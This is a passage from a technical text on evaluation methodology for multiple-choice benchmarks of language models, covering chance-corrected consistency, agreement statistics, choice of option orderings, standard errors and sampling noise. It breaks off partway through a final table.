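Agreement below 1/K is thus a sign that answers follow positions, but only a strong preference lowers it clearly below that level. A model that knows many of the answers will stay well above 1/K even if it picks A whenever it is unsure, so agreement above chance does not show that a model has no position preference. Agreement can also fall slightly below 1/K by luck. For a uniform guesser on ten four-option questions, each asked four times, the consistency rate has a standard deviation of about 0.056 around 0.25. With 1,000 questions the standard deviation is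 0.006, and a rate of 0.22 would be hard to explain as luck.

These values depend on the set of orderings. Over all 24 orderings of four options, each option's content appears at A six times, so a model that always answers A sometimes chooses the same content again. Its consistency rate is 60/276 = 0.217 and its corrected value is −0.04, compared with −0.33 over the four rotations. Reversing five options moves A to E and B to D but leaves the middle option at C. A model that always answers C therefore chooses the same content both times and receives a perfect corrected score of 1, whereas a model that always answers A receives −0.25. If an evaluator tests five-option questions only in the original and reversed order, this score cannot distinguish a model that always picks the middle option from one that knows every answer.

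### Baselines taken from the answers themselves

Researchers who study agreement between people rarely use a fixed 1/K. They usually estimate chance agreement from how often each category occurs. If two doctors both diagnose flu in 90% of patients, they will often agree even if neither examines anyone. Three well-known statistics use the correction formula above and differ only in the chance term:

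- Cohen's kappa multiplies the share of each category in one rater's answers by its share in the other's, and adds up the products.
- Scott's pi averages the two raters' shares first, then squares each average and adds up the squares.
- Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's approach to more than two raters.

To apply them here, we can treat each ordering as a rater. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because the options can be permuted and the questions share no common categories. For example, "Heat" on the radiator question has nothing in common with the first option of a question about contract law.

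The ten-question table shows how serious this problem can be. The numbers 0 to 3 for the contents are arbitrary, since they only record the original order. Suppose we renumber the contents of each question so that the correct one is 0, by swapping its number with that of the content that was 0 before. The model's answers and the share of pairs that agree stay the same.

| Statistic | Orderings compared | Original numbering | Correct content numbered 0 |
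|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett's S | rotations 0 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | rotations 0 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Scott's pi | rotations 0 and 2 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Bennett's S | all four | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Fleiss' kappa | all four | 0.64 | 0.39 |

In the original numbering, the 40 answers fall almost evenly on the four numbers (10, 9, 11 and 10), so all the chance terms are close to 0.25 and the choice of statistic hardly matters. After the relabelling, 29 of the 40 answers have the number 0. Chance agreement under Fleiss' kappa is then 0.56 instead of 0.25. This lowers the corrected value from 0.64 to 0.39, although a measure of order dependence should not depend on where the correct answers are stored.

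Using letters as the categories has the advantage that every question has an A, but a model that is always right then gets an observed agreement of 0 over the rotations, which corrects to −1/3. For a model that always answers A, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so the corrected score is 0/0, which is undefined.

It is also wrong to measure agreement on content but calculate the chance term from the letters. A stronger preference for one letter raises this chance term, but over the rotations that preference makes agreement on content less likely. In the ten-question table, the letters A, B, C and D receive 15, 11, 8 and 6 answers, so the chance term is 0.279. Random draws with those letter shares would agree on content in only 0.240 of pairs.

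Frequency-based baselines make sense when every item has the same categories. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, use Scott's pi to compare graders, who mark every reply either right or wrong. Even then, the values can differ for reasons other than reliability. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026) has three models label the steps of arguments with a fixed set of relations and measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also uses a frequency-based baseline. Alpha is 0.748 for mathematical texts and 0.551 for legal ones. Part of the gap may arise because one relation dominates in the legal texts, which raises chance agreement and lowers alpha even if the raw agreement is the same.

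Recording only whether each answer is right or wrong gives all multiple-choice questions the same categories. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) does this with Fleiss' kappa to measure whether a model solves the same problems in different languages. The method requires an answer key, and it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. On question 7 of the ten-question table, where the model chooses four different contents, half the pairs would agree because three of the four answers are wrong. Goel and colleagues' replacement also uses the answer key, because it derives chance agreement from the accuracy of the models compared.

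The fixed 1/K is therefore the better default for comparing answers to the same questions under different orderings. It requires no answer key, doesn't depend on how anyone numbers the options, and is the same for every model. If the questions have different numbers of options, the baseline is the average of 1/K over the questions.

### Different baselines within one test suite

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) apply the fixed correction to a related problem. They ask a model to produce something with a given property, and then ask the same model whether the result has that property. The baseline depends on the number of possible answers, which varies across their 12 tests. Ten are yes-or-no judgments with a baseline of 1/2. The other two are multiple-choice tests, with baselines of 1/4 and 1/5. In the test with the 1/5 baseline, the model rewrites a five-option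 question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, and then answers the rewritten question.

The correction can remove most of the difference between two raw scores. On the "None of the above" test, Claude Opus 4.5 has a corrected value of 0.31, which corresponds to a raw agreement of about 0.45. On a yes-or-no test about correct answers with wrong explanations, its raw agreement is much higher, at 0.67, but its corrected value is only 0.33. Both corrected values have a standard error of 0.21, so these data don't show a real difference between the two tests.

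Some of the corrected values are negative. When Mistral Large had to write an invalid example of a concept and then say whether it was invalid, it agreed with itself only 28% of the time, which corrects to −0.44. As with the model that always answers A, we can't tell the cause from the negative value. Mistral Large may have written examples that were actually valid, or it may lean towards answering "no".

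Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't separated self-consistency from a tendency to answer yes. In their yes-or-no tests, the model counts as consistent when it affirms that its output has the property. Without judging anything, a model that always said yes would score 1 and one that always said no would score −1. A baseline of 1/2 corrects for random guessing but not for a fixed habit. Reordering options over the rotations prevents such a habit from raising the score, because always picking the same letter lowers it.

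### Is 1/K too low?

Few models guess uniformly among all the options. A model that rules out two of four options and guesses between the other two agrees with itself half the time. With a baseline of 1/4, it scores (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.33, even though its final choice is always a guess. One argument is that the baseline should be 1/2 if most of a model's uncertainty is of this kind.

There is evidence that models hesitate between only a few options. Ok and colleagues measured how close in probability the top two options were in the original order. When a question whose answer changes under rotation is compared with one whose answer doesn't, the top two options are closer in the first question about 85% of the time. This is consistent with answers changing mainly where two options compete.

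But the two candidates can change with the ordering. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini's candidates were heat and whichever option stood at A, so each of the four options was a serious candidate in at least one rotation. A baseline of 1/2 assumes that the same two options are the candidates in every ordering, and we can't tell that from the probabilities in one ordering.

The wording of the options might also raise chance agreement above 1/K, because a model that ignored the questions could still favour certain contents. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to find the correct answer from the options alone. It reached 39% accuracy on MMLU, where uniform guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%, so some wrong options can evidently be recognised from their text. A guesser that picked the correct content with these probabilities and spread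 the rest evenly would have a chance agreement of 0.28 on MMLU and 0.21 on MMLU-Pro. These figures are probably too high for most models, because Qwen3-4B reached those accuracies only after training on such options. Without that training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro, which implies a chance agreement of 0.12.

The best reply to the objection is that 1/K is the agreement expected from a model with no information about the options. A model that rules out two wrong options under every ordering has some information, and that information doesn't depend on the order. Its corrected value of 0.33 is partial credit for this. With a baseline of 1/2, its corrected value would be 0, the same as for a model that guesses on two-option questions.

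As the objection shows, a corrected consistency rate can have more than one explanation. A value of 0.33 on four-option questions could come from a model that always guesses between two options, or from one that always answers a third of the questions correctly and guesses uniformly on the rest. Both have a raw consistency rate of 0.50, but their flip rates over four orderings differ, at 0.875 for the first model and 0.66 for the second.

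The choice of baseline also matters more when the score is lower. A consistency rate of 0.95 corrects to 0.93 with a baseline of 1/4 and to 0.90 with a baseline of 1/2. For the ten-question table, the same change lowers the corrected value from 0.644 to 0.467. Near the guessing level, whether the model seems to know anything at all depends on the baseline, so conclusions about weak models are much less secure than those about strong ones.

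### What the number of options does by itself

The correction removes only the arithmetic effect of K. More options can also make a question harder, for instance by adding a tempting wrong answer. Comparing MMLU with MMLU-Pro can't isolate this effect. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) point out in *Rigel-Ladon* that MMLU-Pro introduced harder questions when it went from four options to ten. Accuracy fell by 16% to 33%, and both changes may have contributed. The added wrong options also came from a different source, GPT-4 Turbo. If a model is less consistent on MMLU-Pro even after the correction, the cause could be the number of options, the questions or the style of the new options.

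A cleaner design keeps the questions the same and varies only the number of options. Lee and Son (2026) did this in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, where models had to find the one misspelt Korean sentence in a list of 4 to 100. Lee and Son used the same 30 misspelt sentences throughout, and for each one they drew new correct sentences and a new order 1,000 times. They drew the correct sentences from either an easy pool or a full pool that included harder ones. They rescaled accuracy with the correction formula, using 1/K as the chance level for K options.

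| Model | Easy pool, 4 options | Easy pool, 100 options | Full pool, 4 options | Full pool, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| A.X-4.0 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Even after the correction, every model does worse with 100 options, so the number of options has a real effect. The size of that effect depends heavily on which options are added. With 100 options, EXAONE scores 0.71 when the other sentences are easy and 0.13 when some are hard. Lee and Son also padded shorter lists to the length of longer ones and concluded that the main difficulty is ranking so many candidates, not reading a longer prompt.

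Position mattered more in the hardest condition, which had 100 options from the full pool. There, HyperCLOVAX-Think chose one of the first ten positions 53 percentage points more often than the correct answer appeared in them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the excess was under 2 points. So some models follow position more when there are more options, which would further lower their agreement across orderings. Lee and Son didn't measure that agreement, and choosing among 100 similar sentences is very different from answering an ordinary benchmark question.

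Khan and colleagues covered more usual numbers, from 2 to 35. They tested Laya, a small model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Every longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. They found that the odds of a correct answer (the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones) fall roughly as a power of K − 1:

odds of a correct answer ∝ (K − 1)^(−c), with c between 0.68 and 0.88.

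For a uniform guesser the odds are exactly 1/(K − 1), so c is 1. Laya's odds fall more slowly. When Khan and colleagues fitted the rule to questions with up to six options, it predicted accuracy on questions with seven to twelve options to within 0.6 percentage points on average. It failed on a pool of 35 options from five kinds of question, where the errors were 5 to 11 points for questions with more than twelve options. They tested one family of small models on synthetic texts, so the exponent may not apply to chat models.

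Other results are mixed. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) compared accuracy with five and eleven options. On 300 arithmetic problems, accuracy did not differ significantly for GPT-4o and the Llama models, but on 300 items from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, it differed significantly for every model. The paper also cites an earlier finding that accuracy hardly changes between two, three and four options.

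*Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained models on questions with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 options and tested each model on all five versions. Each model did best when the test had as many options as its training questions, and worse as the mismatch grew. A model trained mostly on four-option questions might lose accuracy on ten-option questions simply because the format is unfamiliar.

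Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy. For order dependence itself, Khan and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that it grows with the number of options in models similar to Laya. An evaluator could test whether the same holds for a chat model by taking ten-option questions, randomly removing wrong options to make four-option and two-option versions, and computing the corrected consistency rate for each version over its own rotations. The removal has to be random because keeping only the most tempting wrong options would again change the difficulty of the options along with their number.

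## How many orderings are enough, and which ones?

A four-option question has 24 orderings, and most evaluators test two to four of them. The number and choice of orderings greatly affect some statistics but barely affect others.

### What an extra ordering does to each statistic

As an evaluator adds orderings, the flip rate can only rise, and the ten-question table shows how fast this happens. If the evaluator had run only two or three of the four rotations, the statistics would have had these values, averaged over every possible choice of rotations:

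| Rotations used | Flip rate | Consistency rate | Modal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.350 | 0.733 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.733 | 0.825 |

When an evaluator draws orderings at random, the expected consistency rate is the same for two orderings as for 24. The rate is an average over pairs of answers, and each pair has the same chance of agreeing. Extra orderings only make the estimate more precise. The modal share falls a little as orderings are added, because part of the lead of the most frequent content is due to chance when there are few answers.

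Suppose that, on one question, a model chooses the content of one option under 18 of the 24 orderings and that of another option under the other 6. There are 10,626 ways to pick four of the 24 orderings. All four come from the 18 in 3,060 of these draws, and from the 6 in 15. The question therefore looks stable, and does not count as a flip, in 3,075 of the 10,626 draws, or 28.9%.

If a model picks one option under 18 of a question's 24 possible orderings and another option under the other 6, the question looks stable in 61% of random draws of two orderings and 6% of draws of eight. The evaluator needs 19 different orderings to be sure of seeing the change. If the model picks the second option under just one ordering, 83% of draws of four miss it. Even if the 24 orderings split evenly between two options, the question looks stable in 9.3% of draws of four.

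### The designs

An evaluator can choose the orderings in several ways:

| Design | Calls per question, 4 options | Calls per question, 10 options | Balanced? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and reversal | 2 | 2 | Only with two options | Changes that need a content at a position it never takes |
| Rotations | 4 | 10 | Yes | Changes that depend on which options are neighbours |
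| Other Latin squares | 4 | 10 | Yes | Depends on the square |
| m random orderings | m | m | Only on average | Rare changes, and by bad luck common ones |
| All orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | Yes | Nothing |

With two options, there are only two orderings, so testing the original and its reversal is the same as testing all rotations or every possible ordering. These designs reveal different kinds of change when there are more than two options.

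Suppose the model gives the second answer to the question above whenever content 1 is at A, which happens in 6 of the 24 orderings. Any balanced set of four orderings puts content 1 at A exactly once, so the evaluator always sees the change. With four random orderings, the evaluator misses it 28.9% of the time, as before. An evaluator who uses only the original order and its reversal misses it, because content 1 is at B in one and at C in the other.

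Rotations have a different weakness, because the options mostly keep their neighbours. Content 1 comes directly after content 0 in three of the four rotations, and never directly after content 2. If the second answer appeared only when content 1 directly followed content 2, which also happens in 6 of the 24 orderings, all four rotations would give the same answer.

Some Latin squares avoid this. A Latin square is a table with one ordering per row, in which every content appears once in each row and once in each column. Four options allow 24 such sets of orderings, including the rotations. Another set is 0123, 1302, 3210 and 2031. Like the rotations, it takes four calls and puts each content in each position once, but it also puts each content directly after each of the others exactly once. Statisticians call this a Williams design. Because it includes the original order and its reversal,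 the evaluator can also compute Wei and colleagues' fluctuation rate without extra calls.

Unlike rotations, random orderings give an unbiased estimate of the consistency rate over all 24 orderings. Any two rotations put every option in a different place, whereas only 9 of the 23 orderings other than the original move all four options. Rotations are therefore a harsher test than random orderings for a model that follows positions, which is why the model that always answers A scored 0 over the rotations but 0.217 over all 24 orderings.

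Drawing a new random set of orderings for each question is usually better than using one set for the whole benchmark. An unlucky shared set affects every question, whereas the effects of separate draws largely average out. Every model being compared should still get the same orderings of each question.

### How much do the rotations miss?

Ok and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this. Their study, published in October 2026, covers 41 checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) from seven families of open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the newest date from 2025, so they are well behind today's strongest systems. Each model answered questions from up to 12 benchmarks under every rotation of the answer options. The study used a prompt with no instructions or worked examples and read the answers from the first-token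 probabilities.

For eight of the checkpoints and four benchmarks with four options, they also ran all 24 orderings. This takes six times as many calls as the rotations. The comparison gave these mean flip rates:

| Orderings used | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|
| Four random orderings | 0.357 |
| Four rotations | 0.377 |
| Other balanced sets of four | 0.382 |
| All 24 orderings | 0.472 |

The choice of balanced set hardly mattered, as the means for the other sets ranged only from 0.375 to 0.387. None of these sets contains both an ordering and its reversal, so the comparison doesn't show whether the Williams design would reveal more changes. The rotations gave a higher flip rate than the average set of four orderings for every combination of model and benchmark. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if some changes depend on an option's content reaching a particular position.

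The flip rate over the four rotations is 0.095 lower than the rate over all 24 orderings, a shortfall of about 20%. When Ok and colleagues calculated the shortfall separately for each combination of model and benchmark, it averaged 25.7%. This average is higher because the shortfall tends to be proportionally larger where the full flip rate is low. A low flip rate over four orderings therefore deserves more caution than a high one.

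The rotations nevertheless put the models in almost the right order. The rank correlation between the two flip rates, which is 1 when both produce the same ranking, was 0.997. Between four random orderings and the rotations, it was 0.999. Correlations this high are easier to reach when the flip rates being ranked are far apart, and these came from both easy and hard benchmarks. Two models with nearly equal flip rates on one benchmark could still swap ranks.

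The rotations are much less reliable for individual questions. When Ok and colleagues used another balanced set of four orderings, answers changed on 10.5% of the questions that had been stable under the rotations. The mean flip rates imply that about 15% of those stable questions (0.095 out of 0.623) would change under at least one of the 24 orderings. Some of these changes affect whether the answer is right. In the data from six of the checkpoints, the rotations revealed only 76.9% of the questions whose correctness depended on the order.

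Four orderings are therefore enough to rank models that differ clearly, but not to certify that a particular answer is stable. Two orderings can be enough to prove that an answer depends on the order, but proving that it doesn't requires testing all 24 orderings of four options. With ten options, there are too many orderings to test them all. But if 59 random orderings all give the same answer, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all orderings would give a different one.

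There is no comparable test of the rotations for ten-option questions. Ten rotations are a tiny fraction of the possible orderings, so the shortfall may differ from the one measured with four options.

### Which cheap statistics track the full flip rate?

An evaluator who can't run every ordering might use a statistic calculated from a few orderings instead. In *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025) tested several such statistics on ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They ran every ordering of the answer options in 17 tasks with two, four or five options per question, and calculated the flip rate over the full set. They then measured how well each statistic predicted that rate with R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

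| Statistic | Original and reversal | One random pair | Rotations | K random orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate over these orderings | 0.829 | 0.479 | 0.953 | 0.941 |
| Share of questions right under all of them | 0.870 | 0.831 | 0.923 | 0.914 |
| Average probability of the correct option | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Sensitivity gap | 0.640 | 0.235 | 0.896 | 0.866 |

The flip rate over the rotations is the best predictor, and the flip rate over K random orderings is nearly as good. A high R² means that one flip rate closely follows the other, not that the two are equal. This agrees with Ok and colleagues' finding that the rotations give too low a flip rate but nearly the right ranking.

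Pairs of orderings do worse, and random pairs do much worse than the reversal. One likely reason is that the two orderings in a random pair may differ very little. With four options, 6 of the 23 possible changes only swap two options, while the reversal moves all four. The 0.479 also comes from a single random selection of orderings. When Goliakova and colleagues drew 100 random pairs for each benchmark, the flip rate and the sensitivity gap varied more from draw to draw than any other statistic.

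The probability of the correct option, by contrast, predicts the full flip rate about equally well with every subset of orderings, even the original order alone. An evaluator can therefore roughly estimate order sensitivity from a single benchmark run in the original order. But this requires the answer key and the model's probabilities, and it cannot show which questions' answers would change.

For a single number that reflects both the ordinary score and the full flip rate, Goliakova and colleagues prefer "worst accuracy", the share of questions answered correctly under every ordering. For order dependence alone, they recommend the flip rate measured across the rotations.

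### Do ten random orderings settle the matter?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues used ten orderings per question in *Stable Scores, Unstable Answers* (October 2026), which is mainly about choosing video frames for models that answer questions about videos. They first measured the effect of option order, to separate it from the effect of the frames. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each question's options appeared in their original order and in nine random orders, which were the same for all three models.

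Overall, 54.0% of the answers changed at least once over the ten orderings, although no model's accuracy on a benchmark varied by more than 5.8 points. To see whether ten orderings were enough, Zhu and colleagues recalculated the flip rate from random subsets of the ten:

| Orderings | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 25.3% | 36.4% | 42.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% | 54.0% |

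These figures all come from the same answers, yet the flip rate more than doubles between two orderings and ten. The consistency rate would have stayed at about 0.75, because it equals one minus the flip rate for random pairs of orderings. A difference between a flip rate from four orderings and one from ten is therefore mostly due to the number of orderings.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ten-ordering rate has converged. One of their three reasons is that each extra ordering adds less to the rate than the one before, from 11.1 points for the third to about 1 point each for the ninth and tenth. But the rate was still rising at the tenth ordering, and ten orderings cover fewer than half of the 24 possible for questions with four options and a twelfth of the 120 possible for questions with five. Zhu and colleagues call the rate a lower bound for these questions.

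They also point out that the ten orderings include all six possible ones for every three-option question. The 63.5% flip rate for those questions is therefore exact, but they make up only a quarter of the data. The remaining argument is that the confidence interval is narrow, from 52.1% to 55.8%. But that interval measures uncertainty from the choice of questions, not whether more orderings would raise the flip rate. The 54.0% figure is best read as a precise estimate for ten orderings and a minimum for all possible orderings.

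The study also shows how much a two-ordering test can miss. On the 1,298 questions whose ten orderings included an exact reversal, comparing only the original and the reversal gave a rate of 32.2%, while comparing all ten orderings gave 58.3%.

With many options, even testing every rotation takes many model calls, so some evaluators mix designs. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested Laya, the small model from the previous section, on 951 questions. They used every rotation for questions with three or five options, but only six random orderings for the 270 questions with twelve. This took 3,893 calls. Using all twelve rotations for the twelve-option questions would have added 1,620.

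Using fewer orderings makes the results harder to compare. Laya's answers changed on 33.0% of the five-option questions and 26.7% of the twelve-option ones, but six orderings show each of twelve options in at most half of the positions. The questions also cover different subjects, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of the number of options. A chance-corrected consistency rate would have been less affected by the number of orderings.

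### How uncertain is the result?

Even with every ordering, a flip rate depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. If the questions are a random sample, its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the value for all questions of that kind, is

√(F(1 − F) / N),

where F is the flip rate and N the number of questions. For a flip rate of 0.38 on 500 questions this gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side, from roughly 34% to 42%.

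N is the number of questions, not the number of answers. Four answers to the same question resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to four different questions. The ten-question table has 40 answers, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.071 for the accuracy of 0.725. The standard error is 0.115 when calculated from each question's share of right answers, so the 40 answers carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. For the consistency rate, treating all 60 pairs of answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.057, about half the correct value of 0.117.

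A bootstrap avoids the problem for any of these statistics. The evaluator draws N questions at random from the N in the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, and includes all the answers to a question each time it is drawn. The evaluator then calculates the statistic on this sample, repeats the procedure perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Using this method, Khan and L report a flip rate of 25.8% for Laya, with an interval from 22.9% to 28.7%. Kamal and colleagues instead use generalized estimating equations, a regression method that allows for the similarity between answers to the same question.

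The interval should also account for several models answering the same questions. Zhu and colleagues' 54.0% comes from 4,500 combinations of model and question, but these cover only 1,500 questions, and the models tend to change their answers on the same ones. Treating the combinations as independent would give an interval of about ±1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues resampled whole questions, keeping the three models' results together, and got about ±1.9 points.

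A comparison of two models is more precise when they tend to change their answers on the same questions. On one of the video benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL had a flip rate of 52.8% and Qwen3-VL had one of 40.8%, and both changed their answers on the same 32.0% of the questions. Because the models answered the same 500 questions, the 12-point difference has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 points if they had answered different sets of 500.

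The right unit to resample depends on the claim. For most of their conclusions about how methods affect models, Ok and colleagues resampled whole checkpoints, because they wanted to know whether the result would hold for other models. An interval computed this way accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of questions. An evaluator who reports the flip rate of one model on one benchmark has to resample the questions.

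### More questions or more orderings?

For a fixed number of calls, an evaluator can measure accuracy and the consistency rate more precisely by using more questions with fewer orderings per question. Suppose a large benchmark has the same mix of questions as the ten-question table, and the evaluator can make 2,000 calls. The standard error for accuracy is 1.0 points with one ordering each for 2,000 questions and 1.5 points with four rotations each for 500. The consistency rate needs at least two orderings per question. Its standard error is 1.4 points with a random pair of rotations each for 1,000 questions and 1.6 points with four rotations each for 500.

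The flip rate allows no such free exchange, since its value changes with the number of orderings. At the mean rates that Ok and colleagues found, 2,000 calls would buy either of these estimates:

| Design | Questions | Expected flip rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rotations | 500 | 0.377 | 2.2 points |
| All 24 orderings | 83 | 0.472 | 5.5 points |

The four rotations are better for comparing models. They underestimate every model's flip rate, but this hardly affects the ranking, whereas a standard error of 5.5 points would hide most differences. Any further calls are then better used on new questions. When the goal is to estimate how many questions are order-dependent at all, the rotations' underestimate of 9.5 points is more than four times the standard error of 2.2 points, and adding questions would not reduce it.

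A two-stage test can give both. The evaluator runs the rotations on all 500 questions, finds about 310 that look stable, and then runs the other 20 orderings on a random 100 of these. If the answers to 15 of the 100 change, the estimated flip rate over all 24 orderings is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.15 = 0.47, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. This takes at most 4,000 calls, and fewer if the evaluator stops testing a question once its answer has changed. Spending 4,000 calls on all 24 orderings of 166 questions would give a standard error of 3.9 points.

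Extra orderings are also the only option when there are no more questions to ask. Ok and colleagues' version of TruthfulQA has only 219 questions. If a claim concerns only those questions and the model has answered all of them, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty, and the rest comes from untried orderings. But if a model can answer the same prompt differently, each extra call is another chance for a random change, so the flip rate can keep rising even where the order has no effect.

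## How much of the change is only random variation between runs?

Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 95% of the time and one other answer 5% of the time, whatever the order of the options. Random variation alone then makes two runs disagree in 9.5% of cases. The answer changes at least once 18.5% of the time over four orderings, 40% over ten, and 71% over all 24.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

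A setting called the temperature controls how randomly a chat model draws each token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most probable token even more likely. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

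Lowering the temperature reduces random disagreement between runs much more when the model clearly prefers one option than when two options are close. If two options have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two runs disagree 18% of the time at temperature 1 but only 0.1% at temperature 0.3. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini gave "electrical" a probability of 0.56 and "heat" 0.44 under rotation 1. Two random draws would disagree 49% of the time at temperature 1 and still 43% at temperature 0.3.

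Commercial services can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0, and a common explanation is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. A service that processes many users' requests together may group these additions differently each time. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and in a long reply one changed token can alter everything after it.

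How often answers change between identical runs depends on the model and the task. *Merlin* (2026), a paper about removing duplicate text from prompts, sent the same prompts to four commercial services three times at temperature 0. No scores changed when the task was to find a fact in a long text. When the task was to classify questions, the score varied on one of ten examples for GPT-5.1, three of ten for a Llama model, and none for Gemini or Claude. Ten examples are too few for a reliable rate, and a switch between two wrong answers wouldn't change the score.

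*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) measures the same kind of leftover variation on 150 tasks in which a model has to call a software tool correctly. It repeats each task five times at the most deterministic sampling setting, and warns that the result may not hold under ordinary production settings. A repeat test therefore has to use the same settings as the reordering test it accompanies.

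### Ten runs of the same benchmark

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, studied the effect of temperature by asking models every question ten times without changing the options. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, the shares of such questions were:

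| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The first three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the others have roughly 50 to 70 billion. The larger models are much more consistent, although Pinhanez and colleagues caution that large models are more likely to have seen the benchmark in training. Size isn't the only factor, since a small model trained on medical data answered 96% of the medical exam questions in MedQA consistently at temperature 0.3.

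These figures imply a minimum flip rate even when nothing is reordered. If at most eight of a question's ten answers agree, four of them picked at random will include a disagreement at least two thirds of the time. Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 21% of the questions this inconsistently at temperature 0.3, so four identical calls per question would produce a flip rate of at least 14%. At temperature 1.0 the minimum is 33%, compared with 4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

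A model's accuracy can be stable across runs even when many of its individual answers change. At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B-instruct's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points over the ten runs, although half the questions had inconsistent answers. The repeat test is therefore still needed when the benchmark score is stable.

### How noise inflates a flip rate

Repeat disagreement is how often two runs of the same question in the same ordering give different answers. A flip rate over four rotations compares four calls instead of two, so it differs from repeat disagreement even when the order has no effect.

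Take a question on which the model gives one answer with probability a and another with probability 1 − a under every ordering. Its repeat disagreement is

r = 2a(1 − a).

Four calls all agree with probability a⁴ + (1 − a)⁴, so the chance of at least one change is

1 − a⁴ − (1 − a)⁴ = 2r − r²/2.

If noise is the only source of variation on a two-answer question, the four-call flip rate divided by the repeat disagreement r is 2 − r/2. Since r lies between 0 and 0.5, the flip rate is 1.75 to 2 times the repeat disagreement. The same range holds for averages over many such questions.

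The ratio can be lower if the answer varies among more than two option contents. A uniform guesser on four-option questions has a repeat disagreement of 0.75 and a four-call flip rate of 0.984, a ratio of 1.31. If the order has no effect, the ratio can't exceed 2, because whenever four answers aren't all the same, at least three of their six pairs disagree.

The upper limit helps interpret results that lack a repeat test. Hanna and Feng ran GPT-4.1 mini at temperature 0 through a commercial service and found a flip rate of 20% on MMLU. Noise could account for all of those flips only if the model's repeat disagreement was at least 10%. If it was lower, the order caused some of them.

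### Comparing reordered runs with repeated ones

A fair control compares two rates, each measured on pairs of runs of the same question. Reorder disagreement is how often two runs with the options in different orders select options with different content. Repeat disagreement is how often this happens when the order stays the same. If the order has no effect, the two rates should be equal.

To see what the comparison measures, let p(c) be the probability that the model chooses content c under the first ordering, and q(c) the probability that it does so under the second. If the runs are independent, then for one question

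repeat disagreement in the first ordering = 1 − Σ p(c)²,

repeat disagreement in the second ordering = 1 − Σ q(c)²,

reorder disagreement = 1 − Σ p(c)q(c),

where Σ means the sum over all contents. Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

½ Σ p(c)² + ½ Σ q(c)² − Σ p(c)q(c) = ½ Σ (p(c) − q(c))².

The right-hand side is half the squared distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if the model chooses each content equally often under both orderings, and positive otherwise. Over many questions, the expected difference is the average of these half squared distances, so it can't be negative either, though a measured difference can fall below 0 by chance.

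For example, suppose a model chooses the right answer 60% of the time under one ordering and 90% under another, and always chooses the same wrong answer otherwise.

| Pair of runs | Calculation | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
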